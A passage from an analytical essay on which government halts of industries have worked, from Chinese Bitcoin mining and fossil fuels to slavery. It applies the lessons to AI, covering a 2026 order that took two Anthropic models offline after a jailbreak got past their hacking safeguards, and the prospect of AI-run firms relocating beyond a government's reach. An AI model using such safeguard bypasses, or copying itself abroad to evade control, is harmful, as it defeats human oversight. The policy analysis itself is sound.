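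The first effect was dramatic. World hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, and declared mining in China fell to zero, according to Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*. These are the shares of world hashrate that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, published for the three countries that changed most, in per cent:

| Country | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 |
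|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 4.1 | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4 | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |

Bitcoin's design helped the industry recover. The software releases new coins at a nearly constant rate, however many machines are competing for them. When 38% of the computing power disappeared, the other 62% shared the same reward. Once the software had adjusted, each machine earned about 1.6 times as many coins as before, so China's ban had made mining more profitable everywhere else. The network's computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses per second, on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record.

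Some countries that took in the miners soon regretted it. Kazakhstan had repeated power cuts in late 2021, and its government raised taxes on mining and began to close unregistered sites. The ban may not have reduced carbon emissions either. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. One likely reason is that the miners no longer used Sichuan's hydropower.

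### The miners who never left

China's share of Bitcoin mining in the Cambridge data jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22.3% in September. Interpreting this jump requires knowing how the researchers located the miners.

Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power and divides the winnings. The pool's servers record each member's internet address, which normally shows the country it connects from. Three or four pools gave the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance their totals by country, and the centre's *Methodology* puts these pools' share at 32% to 38% of world hashrate, the total computing power used for mining. The researchers assumed that the rest of the world's miners were spread out in the same way. This assumption is shaky because several of the pools had been based in China and may have had unusually many Chinese members.

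Miners can also disguise their location by connecting through a server in another country. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany each seemed to have more than 4% of the world's mining, though Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining had grown in either country.

The Cambridge researchers doubted that so many hidden mines could have started up in a month. They thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept mining all summer through foreign servers, then switched back to local ones once they felt safe. Miners had reason to switch back because a distant server slows the connection slightly and costs them some income.

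Their own figures support this. The shares and hashrates they published imply that the world total rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 in August to 137 in September, while reported Chinese mining rose by 30 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere turned off a great many machines when mining was very profitable, close to half of the mining that seemed to return to China was already running there in August but was counted under other countries.

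The fall in June was real, though. Analysts estimate the total hashrate from how quickly the network finds winning numbers, and miners can't hide that by connecting through Ireland. So most of China's machines did stop in the summer of 2021, and many went abroad, but a sizeable minority stayed and hid by using small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. That November, China Daily reported that the economic planning agency would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on mining by state-owned organizations.

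Cambridge's map ends in January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) instead surveyed 49 firms with nearly 48% of world hashrate, but a survey is a poor way to find people who mine illegally. The recent country figures come from Luxor, a company that sells mining hardware and software. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that Luxor combines pool data with machine sales and the spread of the software that runs on the machines. Luxor's figures are therefore not strictly comparable with Cambridge's.

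Luxor estimated that China had 14.1% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate at the end of 2025 (Hashrate Index, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025). By the third quarter of 2026 its share was 12.2%, which still made it the third-largest mining country, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2% (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026). China's 115 EH/s is almost as much computing power as the entire world network had in August 2021, though newer machines are faster, so fewer are needed. In February 2026 eight Chinese government bodies issued a notice that mining remained illegal and that existing projects would be terminated (Reed Smith, *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation*), which suggests that the 2021 ban had not closed them all.

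Mining is now shrinking worldwide, mainly for commercial reasons. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and the middle of 2026, and some mining companies are converting their sites to AI computing. World hashrate has fallen below its level of a year earlier for the first time in five years, according to RBC Crypto's *В Glassnode сравнили тренд в майнинге с исходом из Китая*. Philpot attributes part of the decline in China to enforcement in Xinjiang. But he reports that mining in Venezuela grew by about 20% in one quarter, even though the government had just reaffirmed a total ban. Most miners there work for the state.

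An AI-run firm could leave a country faster than a Bitcoin mine, because its managers are software, which somebody can copy to a foreign data centre without moving any hardware. But any factories, farmland and power stations it owned would have to stay behind.

### Tutoring: the companies closed and the lessons went on

In July 2021, as Bitcoin miners were preparing to leave, China also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, a $100 billion business according to Bloomberg News' *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023). The government wanted to reduce children's workload and parents' expenses, and it objected to how much private capital had gone into education.

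A tutoring company could not move to Kazakhstan, because its teachers, pupils and usually classrooms were all in China. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that education shares lost nearly 60% of their value on the day the policy was announced. By early 2022 the number of companies teaching in person had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number teaching online from 263 to 34. The education ministry told China Daily (2022) that all the remaining companies had become non-profit organizations.

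*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the ban's effect on jobs by comparing cities with many school-age children, which had more tutoring to lose, with cities that had fewer. It put the losses at more than three million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax in a year and a half. Although the government had encouraged arts and sports classes, they shrank too, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of business.

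Parents still wanted tutors, because university places still depended on an exam. Teachers who had taught large classes for a company now taught small groups or single pupils in private, where inspectors were less likely to find them. One mother in Shanghai told The Standard that her son's mathematics lessons had nearly doubled in price, to 300 yuan each. For a country of China's size, inspectors caught very few individual tutors. By February 2022 they had closed 10,100 unlicensed businesses and reprimanded about 1,000 tutors, according to *School students enjoy winter break as tutoring craze abates* (Zou, 2022).

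The evidence on whether children had less tutoring overall is contradictory. Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) reports that average household spending on academic tutoring fell from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 in 2022. Its share of family education spending fell from 14.6% to 7.9%, then rose to 9% in 2023. Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024) also describes an overall fall, but reports that rich families kept their access through expensive underground lessons.

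Liu and colleagues found that the policy increased tutoring. They measured how strictly each city enforced it by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned enforcement, and followed the same families over time. Where enforcement tightened more, children became more likely to have a tutor, usually one to one, and their parents spent more. The poorest quarter of families did not increase their spending, and their children did worse at school.

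Both findings could be right. A comparison between cities cannot detect a fall that happened in all of them, and tutoring may have declined everywhere but less where officials were strict. The spending figures also have problems, because China was still locking down whole cities over COVID-19 in 2022 and parents may not have told interviewers about illegal lessons. It is fairly certain that the ban destroyed the companies but left much of the teaching. That might count as a success for someone worried about the influence of large companies, but it did little for families who hoped to stop paying for lessons.

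### Fossil fuels: known harm and no general order

In 1965, scientific advisers to President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas might change the climate in harmful ways. Governments acknowledged the problem in a 1992 treaty. At a climate conference in Dubai in 2023, nearly 200 countries called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels", but set no date or limit for any fuel. Governments have still not halted the industry 61 years after the 1965 warning.

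Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In 2024 the world burned more than 100 million barrels of oil a day, about 4 trillion cubic metres of gas and a record of nearly 9 billion tonnes of coal. Much of this goes into things people cannot do without. Factories make nitrogen fertilizer mostly from natural gas, and without that fertilizer farmers could feed only about half of the people now alive. Most new steel comes from furnaces that burn coal, and nearly all ships, lorries and aircraft run on oil.

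The fossil fuel industry is closer than any other today to the position of the companies in Critch's story. A government that stopped all fossil fuels next month would cause a famine. The only sensible halt is therefore gradual, which makes it easy to put off for another year.

The harm from burning fossil fuels is spread so widely that each country has a reason to let others act. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage around the world, and a country saves $50 by burning the coal that emits it instead of using a cleaner fuel. The world loses $150. But a country with 1% of the world's economy suffers only about $2 of the damage, so it gains $48. CFCs posed the same problem, but replacing them added very little to the price of a refrigerator, and countries outside the ozone treaty faced trade restrictions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the emissions of rich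 countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target.

Smoke from the same fuels also kills people in the countries that burn them. Estimates range from about 1 million to more than 8 million deaths a year. In principle, this gives every government a selfish reason to act, but these untraceable deaths did not sway German voters in the debate over nuclear power.

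Wind and solar power are now often the cheapest way to generate additional electricity, but only about a fifth of the energy that households, factories and vehicles use reaches them as electricity. Electric cars are replacing some oil use. Fertilizer and steel makers could use hydrogen made with clean electricity, but it costs more and few plants exist. Airlines have no alternative available on a large scale.

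Fossil fuels also have unusually powerful owners. Governments hold most of the world's oil and gas reserves, and several use the proceeds to fund schools, hospitals and armies. Those governments would lose that revenue if they ordered production to stop.

### Britain's last coal power station

Britain has given up only one fossil fuel, coal, and only for generating electricity. Its last coal-fired power station, at Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut down on 30 September 2024, 142 years after the first public one opened in London. Coal supplied about two-thirds of Britain's electricity in 1990, still about 40% in 2012, and 1% by 2023.

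Several changes had already weakened coal power, most of them for reasons other than the climate. In the 1990s newly privatized power companies built stations that burned North Sea gas, because these were cheap and quick to build. European rules on air pollution then forced older coal stations to install expensive filters or close by the end of 2015. Subsidized wind farms took a growing share of the market, and people used less electricity.

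A tax on carbon from power stations, which began in 2013 and reached £18 a tonne in 2015, then displaced most of the remaining coal generation. A coal station emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas station about 0.4, so the tax added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and about £7 to one from gas. That £9 difference was enough to shift generation from coal to gas, because electricity sold for around £40 per megawatt-hour and companies already owned idle gas stations. Coal's share of generation fell from 22% in 2015 to 9% in 2016.

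In November 2015 the British government announced that coal power would end by 2025, and it later brought the date forward to October 2024. Few people were left to resist, because earlier decisions had already reduced the industry to almost nothing, as had happened with leaded gasoline in America. More than a million men had worked in British coal mines in the 1920s. In 1984 and 1985 the government of the time defeated a year-long miners' strike against pit closures. The last deep mine shut in December 2015, a month after the announcement.

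Britain's exit from coal power is good evidence that a country can leave an entrenched fuel behind within about a decade once it has another fuel to replace it. It is weaker evidence about fossil fuels in general. Gas still generated more than a quarter of Britain's electricity in 2024, and even in 2012 Britain's power stations burned less than 1% of the coal the world now burns in a year. Britain has also acted to keep using coal to make steel. In April 2025, when the Chinese owner of the country's last two blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe, seemed ready to shut them down, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed an emergency law to keep them running.

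### The seven questions

| Question | Alcohol | Bitcoin mining in China | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the harm shown? | Yes, for heavy drinking | Yes, for energy use | Yes |
| 2. Was there a replacement? | No | China hardly needed one | For most electricity, but not yet for fertilizer, steel or flying |
| 3. Did part of the industry gain? | No, only bootleggers | No, only miners abroad | Gas gained from coal, but nobody in the industry gains from a general halt |
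| 4. Who could give and enforce the order? | Congress and the states could give it, but not enforce it | The state could close large sites, but not all the small ones | No one has authority over all producers |
| 5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? | Outvoted in 1919, but not for good | Overruled | No |
| 6. Were producers abroad bound? | No | No | No |
| 7. Did the industry need people who could refuse? | Yes, but drinkers and many police officers refused the law instead | Hardly any | Yes, but few have refused |

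The answer to question 6 is no for all three industries, but the effect varied. It mattered less for alcohol because, although smugglers brought whiskey from Canada and rum from the Caribbean, Americans could have made enough at home. It was decisive for Bitcoin mining, since a machine earns the same coins in Texas as in Sichuan. For fossil fuels, it gives every government an excuse to wait for the others.

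Bitcoin mining differs from the other cases on question 7. A brewery, a school or a coal mine stops if enough of its people walk out, and the British government took a year to defeat the striking coal miners even with large stocks of coal. A Bitcoin mine has almost nobody to walk out, so the Chinese government had to find the machines and cut off their electricity, and five years later it had still not found them all.

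## Government orders that have stopped AI products

Some AI products have been much easier to stop than Bitcoin mines. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two most advanced AI models off the market with a single letter, and the company complied in less than five hours. Governments have also delayed a model's release, blocked a chatbot in one country and stopped construction of data centres. None of these orders was aimed at an AI-run firm, since the companies had human managers and sold AI to other people. But these cases are the most direct evidence so far of what happens when a government wants to stop an AI product.

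### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company gave it only to selected organizations, so they could repair their systems first. On 9 June it released a successor, Mythos 5, to trusted partners and put Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards to block its hacking abilities, on general sale.

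Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent a letter at 5:21 p.m. warning of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

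Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before exporting either model to any foreign national anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not tell the company to switch either model off. But American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it therefore had to disable both models for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the result a "global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

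The government could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

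The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but his order also applied to Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether someone who types a question and reads the reply has received an export at all, since that person never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In July, a department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

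The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic tested the technique on older and weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every one of them could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had also clashed with the company before. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

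The June order is weak evidence that a government can recognize a dangerous AI product, but it does show that a government may act without settling whether the product is dangerous. Anthropic got 90 minutes, whereas the makers of lead additives kept regulators arguing about proof for decades.

### What customers lost, and the terms of return

According to Anthropic, the order recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It had been available for three days, and users could return to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous best model, which the order did not affect.

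Legion, a customer that makes software for trial lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A plaintiff has good reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and Legion can't have built much on a three-day-old model. Its more interesting argument was that AI moves so fast that a company can never catch up with its competitors after an interruption. If customers generally think this way, they will object to even a short stop, long before they depend on AI for work they couldn't do without it.

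Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Governments made the same kind of exception in 2020, when they closed restaurants but kept power stations open. In this case, the government took two weeks to decide that some users of a new AI model should regain access before everyone else.

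The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for their research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that the model had got worse.

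The government also wanted the suspension to end quickly. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that a long one could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The pressure to end a suspension would be stronger if it lasted longer or covered more companies.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to around 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

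The government issued no order this time, and there was no legal basis to dispute. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. OpenAI complied but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". It added that a limited release was the surest way to a broad one within weeks.

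The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was "voluntary" in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives, and it is compatible with OpenAI's own explanation. The administration reportedly finished a framework for such reviews in August and kept it secret. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

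Holding back a release is much less disruptive than recalling a product. When GPT-5.6 was held back, nobody had built anything on it, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Stopping the management software in Critch's story before its release would also cause little disruption. But a government that reviews each new model for hacking ability would have no reason to stop one that is only very good at running companies.

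### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy had used a privacy law in a similar way three years earlier. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's public release, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

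Although OpenAI had no office in the EU, it blocked Italian users within about a day and offered refunds to those who had paid. In April the Garante published its conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to return on the 28th without changing the core of ChatGPT. It explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. Proper age checks were to come later.

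The block worked by internet address, so Italians could get round it by connecting through another country, as Chinese Bitcoin miners did. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. Two days of data from one profession is limited evidence, but it suggests that some people had come to rely on ChatGPT within four months, and that within a week they had found a way back to it or managed without it.

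The Garante had less leverage over the Chinese developer DeepSeek than over OpenAI, which had a reason to negotiate because it wanted to do business in Europe. The companies behind DeepSeek told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered DeepSeek's chatbot blocked in January 2025.

### Pauses on data centres

Some American towns and counties have paused new proposals for the data centres that AI products run on. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting proposals for a year, after residents objected to a large data centre planned near the wells that supply their water. DeKalb County, outside Atlanta, extended its pause into 2026. Local governments can do this under their ordinary land-use powers, and they mostly act because of concerns about electricity bills, water and noise.

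These pauses leave existing data centres running, so customers of AI companies lose nothing they already have. A developer turned away by one county can also try the next. A state-wide pause would be harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed one for large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a data centre planned at a closed paper mill in Jay, a town that hoped the project would bring new jobs.

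### What the orders relied on

At least one government has been willing to interrupt a successful AI product. The Trump administration did this to a company that investors had just valued at $965 billion and that was preparing to go public. It acted over a risk that, as far as is publicly known, had not yet hurt anyone.

Each order went to a named company, whose staff carried it out. Anthropic's employees switched off the models while the company was publicly calling the order a mistake. The models also ran in known places. Customers reached Fable 5 through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if Anthropic had refused, the government could have turned to those other large American companies.

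Software is harder to recall once people have their own copies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who said that American export controls on encryption in the 1990s had generally failed. Anyone with a copy of an encryption program could pass it on. Fable's users could connect to the model but had no copy of it. Many other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a letter to the developer would not disable those copies.

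No government stopped many AI companies at once. Anthropic warned that the standard applied to Fable would halt new releases across the industry, but the administration reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on comparable models. The interruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI all ended within a month, and in each case customers could use an older model or a competitor's. They are therefore not evidence that a government could keep AI out of an economy that had no alternative to it.

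### The seven questions

1. Was the harm shown? No, or only in part. The lag was one day for Fable, counting from the call between Amazon's chief executive and the Treasury Secretary. That is by far the shortest of any case, but it comes from a private warning, since nobody had published one.

2. Was there a replacement? Yes, and a very close one. When Fable's new filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

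3. Did part of the industry gain? Anthropic's competitors might have if the ban had lasted, but OpenAI faced limits of its own two weeks later. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had at least $13 billion invested in the company that suffered.

4. Who could give and enforce the order? In Washington one cabinet secretary could, at least until a court said otherwise. Two members of Congress proposed an explicit power in July, in a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026).

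5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? They were overruled. Anthropic's chief executive had argued only days earlier that governments should be able to block dangerous models, so the company was objecting to the procedure more than to the power.

6. Were producers abroad bound? No. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable, and Lutnick's letter did not apply to it.

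7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? It did, but here the government was the one that needed their cooperation. It also needed their expertise. Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington within two days, and Rozenshtein noted that controls on the model's weights could have shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the problem.

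## What the successful halts had in common

Governments have ended or suspended industries as different as slavery and mink farming. In this table, "time to stop" is how long an industry took to disappear or nearly disappear after the binding order that ended the lag.

| Halt | Lag | Time to stop | Size | Share of output replaced | Who gave the order | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
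| CFCs | 16 years | 6 years in rich countries, 20 in poorer ones | 2% of DuPont's revenue | Nearly all | Governments, by treaty | Yes |
| Leaded gasoline, United States | 66 years | 5 years, or 22 from the first limit | Small: about $608 million a year to replace most of the lead | All, except in small planes | Congress | Yes |
| Nuclear power, Germany | No agreed start | 12 years from the 2011 law | A quarter of electricity | All, mostly by coal | Parliament | So far |
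| Coal power, Britain | 50 years | 9 years | 22% of electricity in 2015 | All | The government | So far |
| Ordinary business, 2020 | 11 weeks in California | About a month | Working hours fell 18.2% worldwide | Part | National and local governments | No, by design |
| Mink farming, Denmark | 20 weeks | 3 months | About 1,100 farms | None | The government | Yes |
| Slavery, British colonies | 66 years | 5 years | Owners received 5% to 6% of a year's national income | Most, at a higher price | Parliament | Yes |
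| Slavery, United States | 172 years | At once, after four years of war | Worth more than railways and factories combined | Most, by free workers | Congress and the states | Yes |

No single measure of size covers all eight, so the table gives the most useful figure for each.

Wherever the timing is known, societies took longer to decide to halt an industry than to halt it, except for CFCs in poorer countries. Americans argued about leaded gasoline for 66 years, then got rid of nearly all that was left in five. The difference is partly an illusion, because governments often gave the final order when an industry was already shrinking. British coal power, for example, had shrunk by nearly half in the three years before the government set an end date.

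Most of the industries that closed for good were small parts of the economy. Slavery was the great exception, and ending it took either a huge payment or a war. Governments have stopped a large part of ordinary business only once, in 2020, and they meant to let it restart.

### What every lasting halt needed

In every halt that lasted, somebody could find the producers and make them stop. German reactors were too big to hide. British officials could check the colonies' registers of slaves, and the Union army enforced abolition in the American South. This practical ability to enforce a halt mattered more than legal authority. Danish mink farmers obeyed an order that their government had no legal right to give. Too few police were willing to enforce Prohibition, even though it was in the Constitution.

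An industry is easier to halt when it has few producers. MIT Technology Review contrasts CFCs, which a handful of large chemical companies made, with carbon dioxide, which comes from many different industries. But Britain freed the slaves of thousands of owners, so having few producers is not essential.

A halt also had to leave people able to get what they needed to live. Usually something replaced what was halted, as coal power replaced nuclear power. Nothing replaced Danish mink, but nobody needed fur to survive. The same condition explains which businesses stayed open in 2020 and why no government has ordered fertilizer makers to stop using natural gas.

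In every successful halt, the losers were compensated, defeated or too scattered to fight back. This is nearly true by definition, since a halt that its opponents overturn is not a lasting one. But it still helps to ask in advance whether the losers will be able to reverse a halt. American brewers and drinkers were able to get Prohibition repealed, while slave owners could not restore slavery after their army was defeated.

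### What only helped

A society can halt an industry without proof of harm. Germany gave up nuclear power without evidence that it was worse than coal. But proof may do more to keep a halt in place than to bring it about. Countries are now reversing their nuclear exits, while none has gone back to selling leaded gasoline for cars, which was proven harmful. Proof doesn't guarantee that a halt will last, though. Prohibition lasted only 13 years, even though everyone knew what heavy drinking did.

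A government can also stop an industry that has no replacement, at least for a while. In 2020, governments shut down theatres and cruise lines, which had no replacement, though people soon lost patience with general closures.

Ending CFCs was much easier because some producers stood to gain from it. British abolitionists had no important group of producers on their side, so to end slavery they needed mass petitions, an electoral reform and a payout to slave owners. Britain's earlier ban on the slave trade survived even though it did not bind foreign competitors, who took much of the sugar market. A country can act without allies in the industry or agreement abroad, but with more political effort and greater economic losses.

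Several halts were easier because the industry was already in decline. The Rapid Transition Alliance credits consumer boycotts with shrinking the CFC market before the ban, but this is true only of spray cans, not of refrigeration or foam. German nuclear power had stopped growing long before Fukushima. According to AI Impacts, no company had started building a reactor there since 1982. By contrast, American slavery was still expanding in 1860, and slaveholders went to war to preserve it.

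### A rough measure of cost

A simple formula makes it easier to compare what different halts cost:

yearly cost = output lost × (1 − share replaced) + cost of changing over

Output lost is the value of what the industry used to produce each year. The cost of changing over includes more expensive substitutes, new equipment, compensation and enforcement.

In Germany, other power stations and imports replaced all the lost nuclear electricity, so the share replaced is 1 and the first term is zero. That leaves the higher operating and import costs, which Jarvis and his co-authors estimated at $1.6 billion a year, or about 0.04% of Germany's output.

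For Britain's campaign against slavery, the items in Kaufmann and Pape's estimate fall into two groups. Lost trade, exports, shipping and customs revenue come to 1.57% of national income a year. Dearer sugar, the payment to owners and the naval campaign come to 0.38%. If the merchants and shippers who lost business found nothing else to do, the cost was

1.57 × (1 − 0) + 0.38 = 1.95% of national income.

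The figure was about 1.17% if they replaced half of that business, and 0.38% if they replaced all of it. The share replaced changes the figure fivefold, and it is the hardest number to know.

Before a ban, much of the information about replacements comes from companies that want to prevent it. DuPont warned that ending CFCs could cost the United States more than $135 billion, according to Naam's *The Ozone Layer Success Story*. A fact sheet from the Natural Resources Council of Maine (2013), a campaign group, compares forecasts with later figures. Changing the air conditioner in a new car was expected to add $650 to $1,200 to its price, but the later figure was $40 to $400. A phase-out of halons was called "not possible" in 1989 but was feasible by 1993. The group had an incentive to pick striking examples, but World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* also finds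 that many American industries gave up CFCs faster than expected, more cheaply, or with more benefit to the environment.

The formula leaves out most of what mattered in both cases. For Germany, it omits the extra deaths from air pollution, which cost an estimated $8.7 billion a year, more than five times the amount it counts. For Britain, it omits the freedom of more than 800,000 people, which was the purpose of abolition.

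The formula also doesn't account for how losses are spread. A million people who lose $10 each probably won't fight, but a company that stands to lose $10 million will hire lawyers. And because the formula values everything at market prices, it counts the loss of $1 billion worth of restaurant meals the same as the loss of $1 billion worth of grain in a famine. It could be very wrong for an industry that supplies basic needs.

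### The halts that nobody remembers

People remember these halts because they happened, so the cases show very little about how often governments try and fail to stop an industry, or never try. The ban on alcohol and China's ban on Bitcoin mining only partly correct this bias, because they are also famous cases.

One remedy is to count every case that meets a fixed rule. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, found 147 episodes and pledges of fossil fuel decline in 105 countries and regions between 1960 and 2018. According to IIIEE, a research institute at Lund University, an episode qualified if the fuel lost more than 5% of total electricity supply within ten years. The three researchers then studied the 43 cases in larger electricity systems.

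Declines were faster in smaller countries and where demand for electricity was growing slowly. About half of the scenarios that would limit global warming to 1.5°C require coal in Asia to decline faster than in any of the 43 cases. The only precedents for the other half are countries that replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their energy supply, as Western Europe and Japan did in the 1970s and 1980s. Compared with these cases, Britain's exit from coal looks less like a model for a large, growing economy.

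The count is a good guide to how fast a fuel can decline, but it can't be used to estimate the odds that an attempt will succeed, because it leaves out countries that tried to cut coal and failed. Many of the declines were also not halts, since nobody had decided to end the industry.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because technologies that people considered and dropped leave few traces. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, and hardly anybody remembers the idea. Maas, who has been collecting examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, had about 160 candidates, though many still needed proper study. Some may have been abandoned because they didn't work.

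### Three technologies that people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. Because the project includes only cases of restraint, it can show how restraint works but not how common it is.

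In one study, AI Impacts looked at a form of geoengineering that involves spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. It puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It considers the risks much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. Most climate scientists would probably disagree, since most oppose the spraying.

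Scientists hardly published on solar geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, broke the taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But between 2010 and early 2023, opponents stopped both outdoor experiments that scientists tried to carry out. Governments were then unwilling to use an untested method.

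The study of nuclear power adds an American case in which no law ended the industry. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction. No reactor started in the United States between 1978 and 2013 was later finished. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the country's electricity would have saved $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. It is not sure whether anyone intended the rules to halt construction.

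The third study covers human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines after ordinary trials. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have sped up approval by one to eight months and saved at least 720,000 years of life. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not running them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

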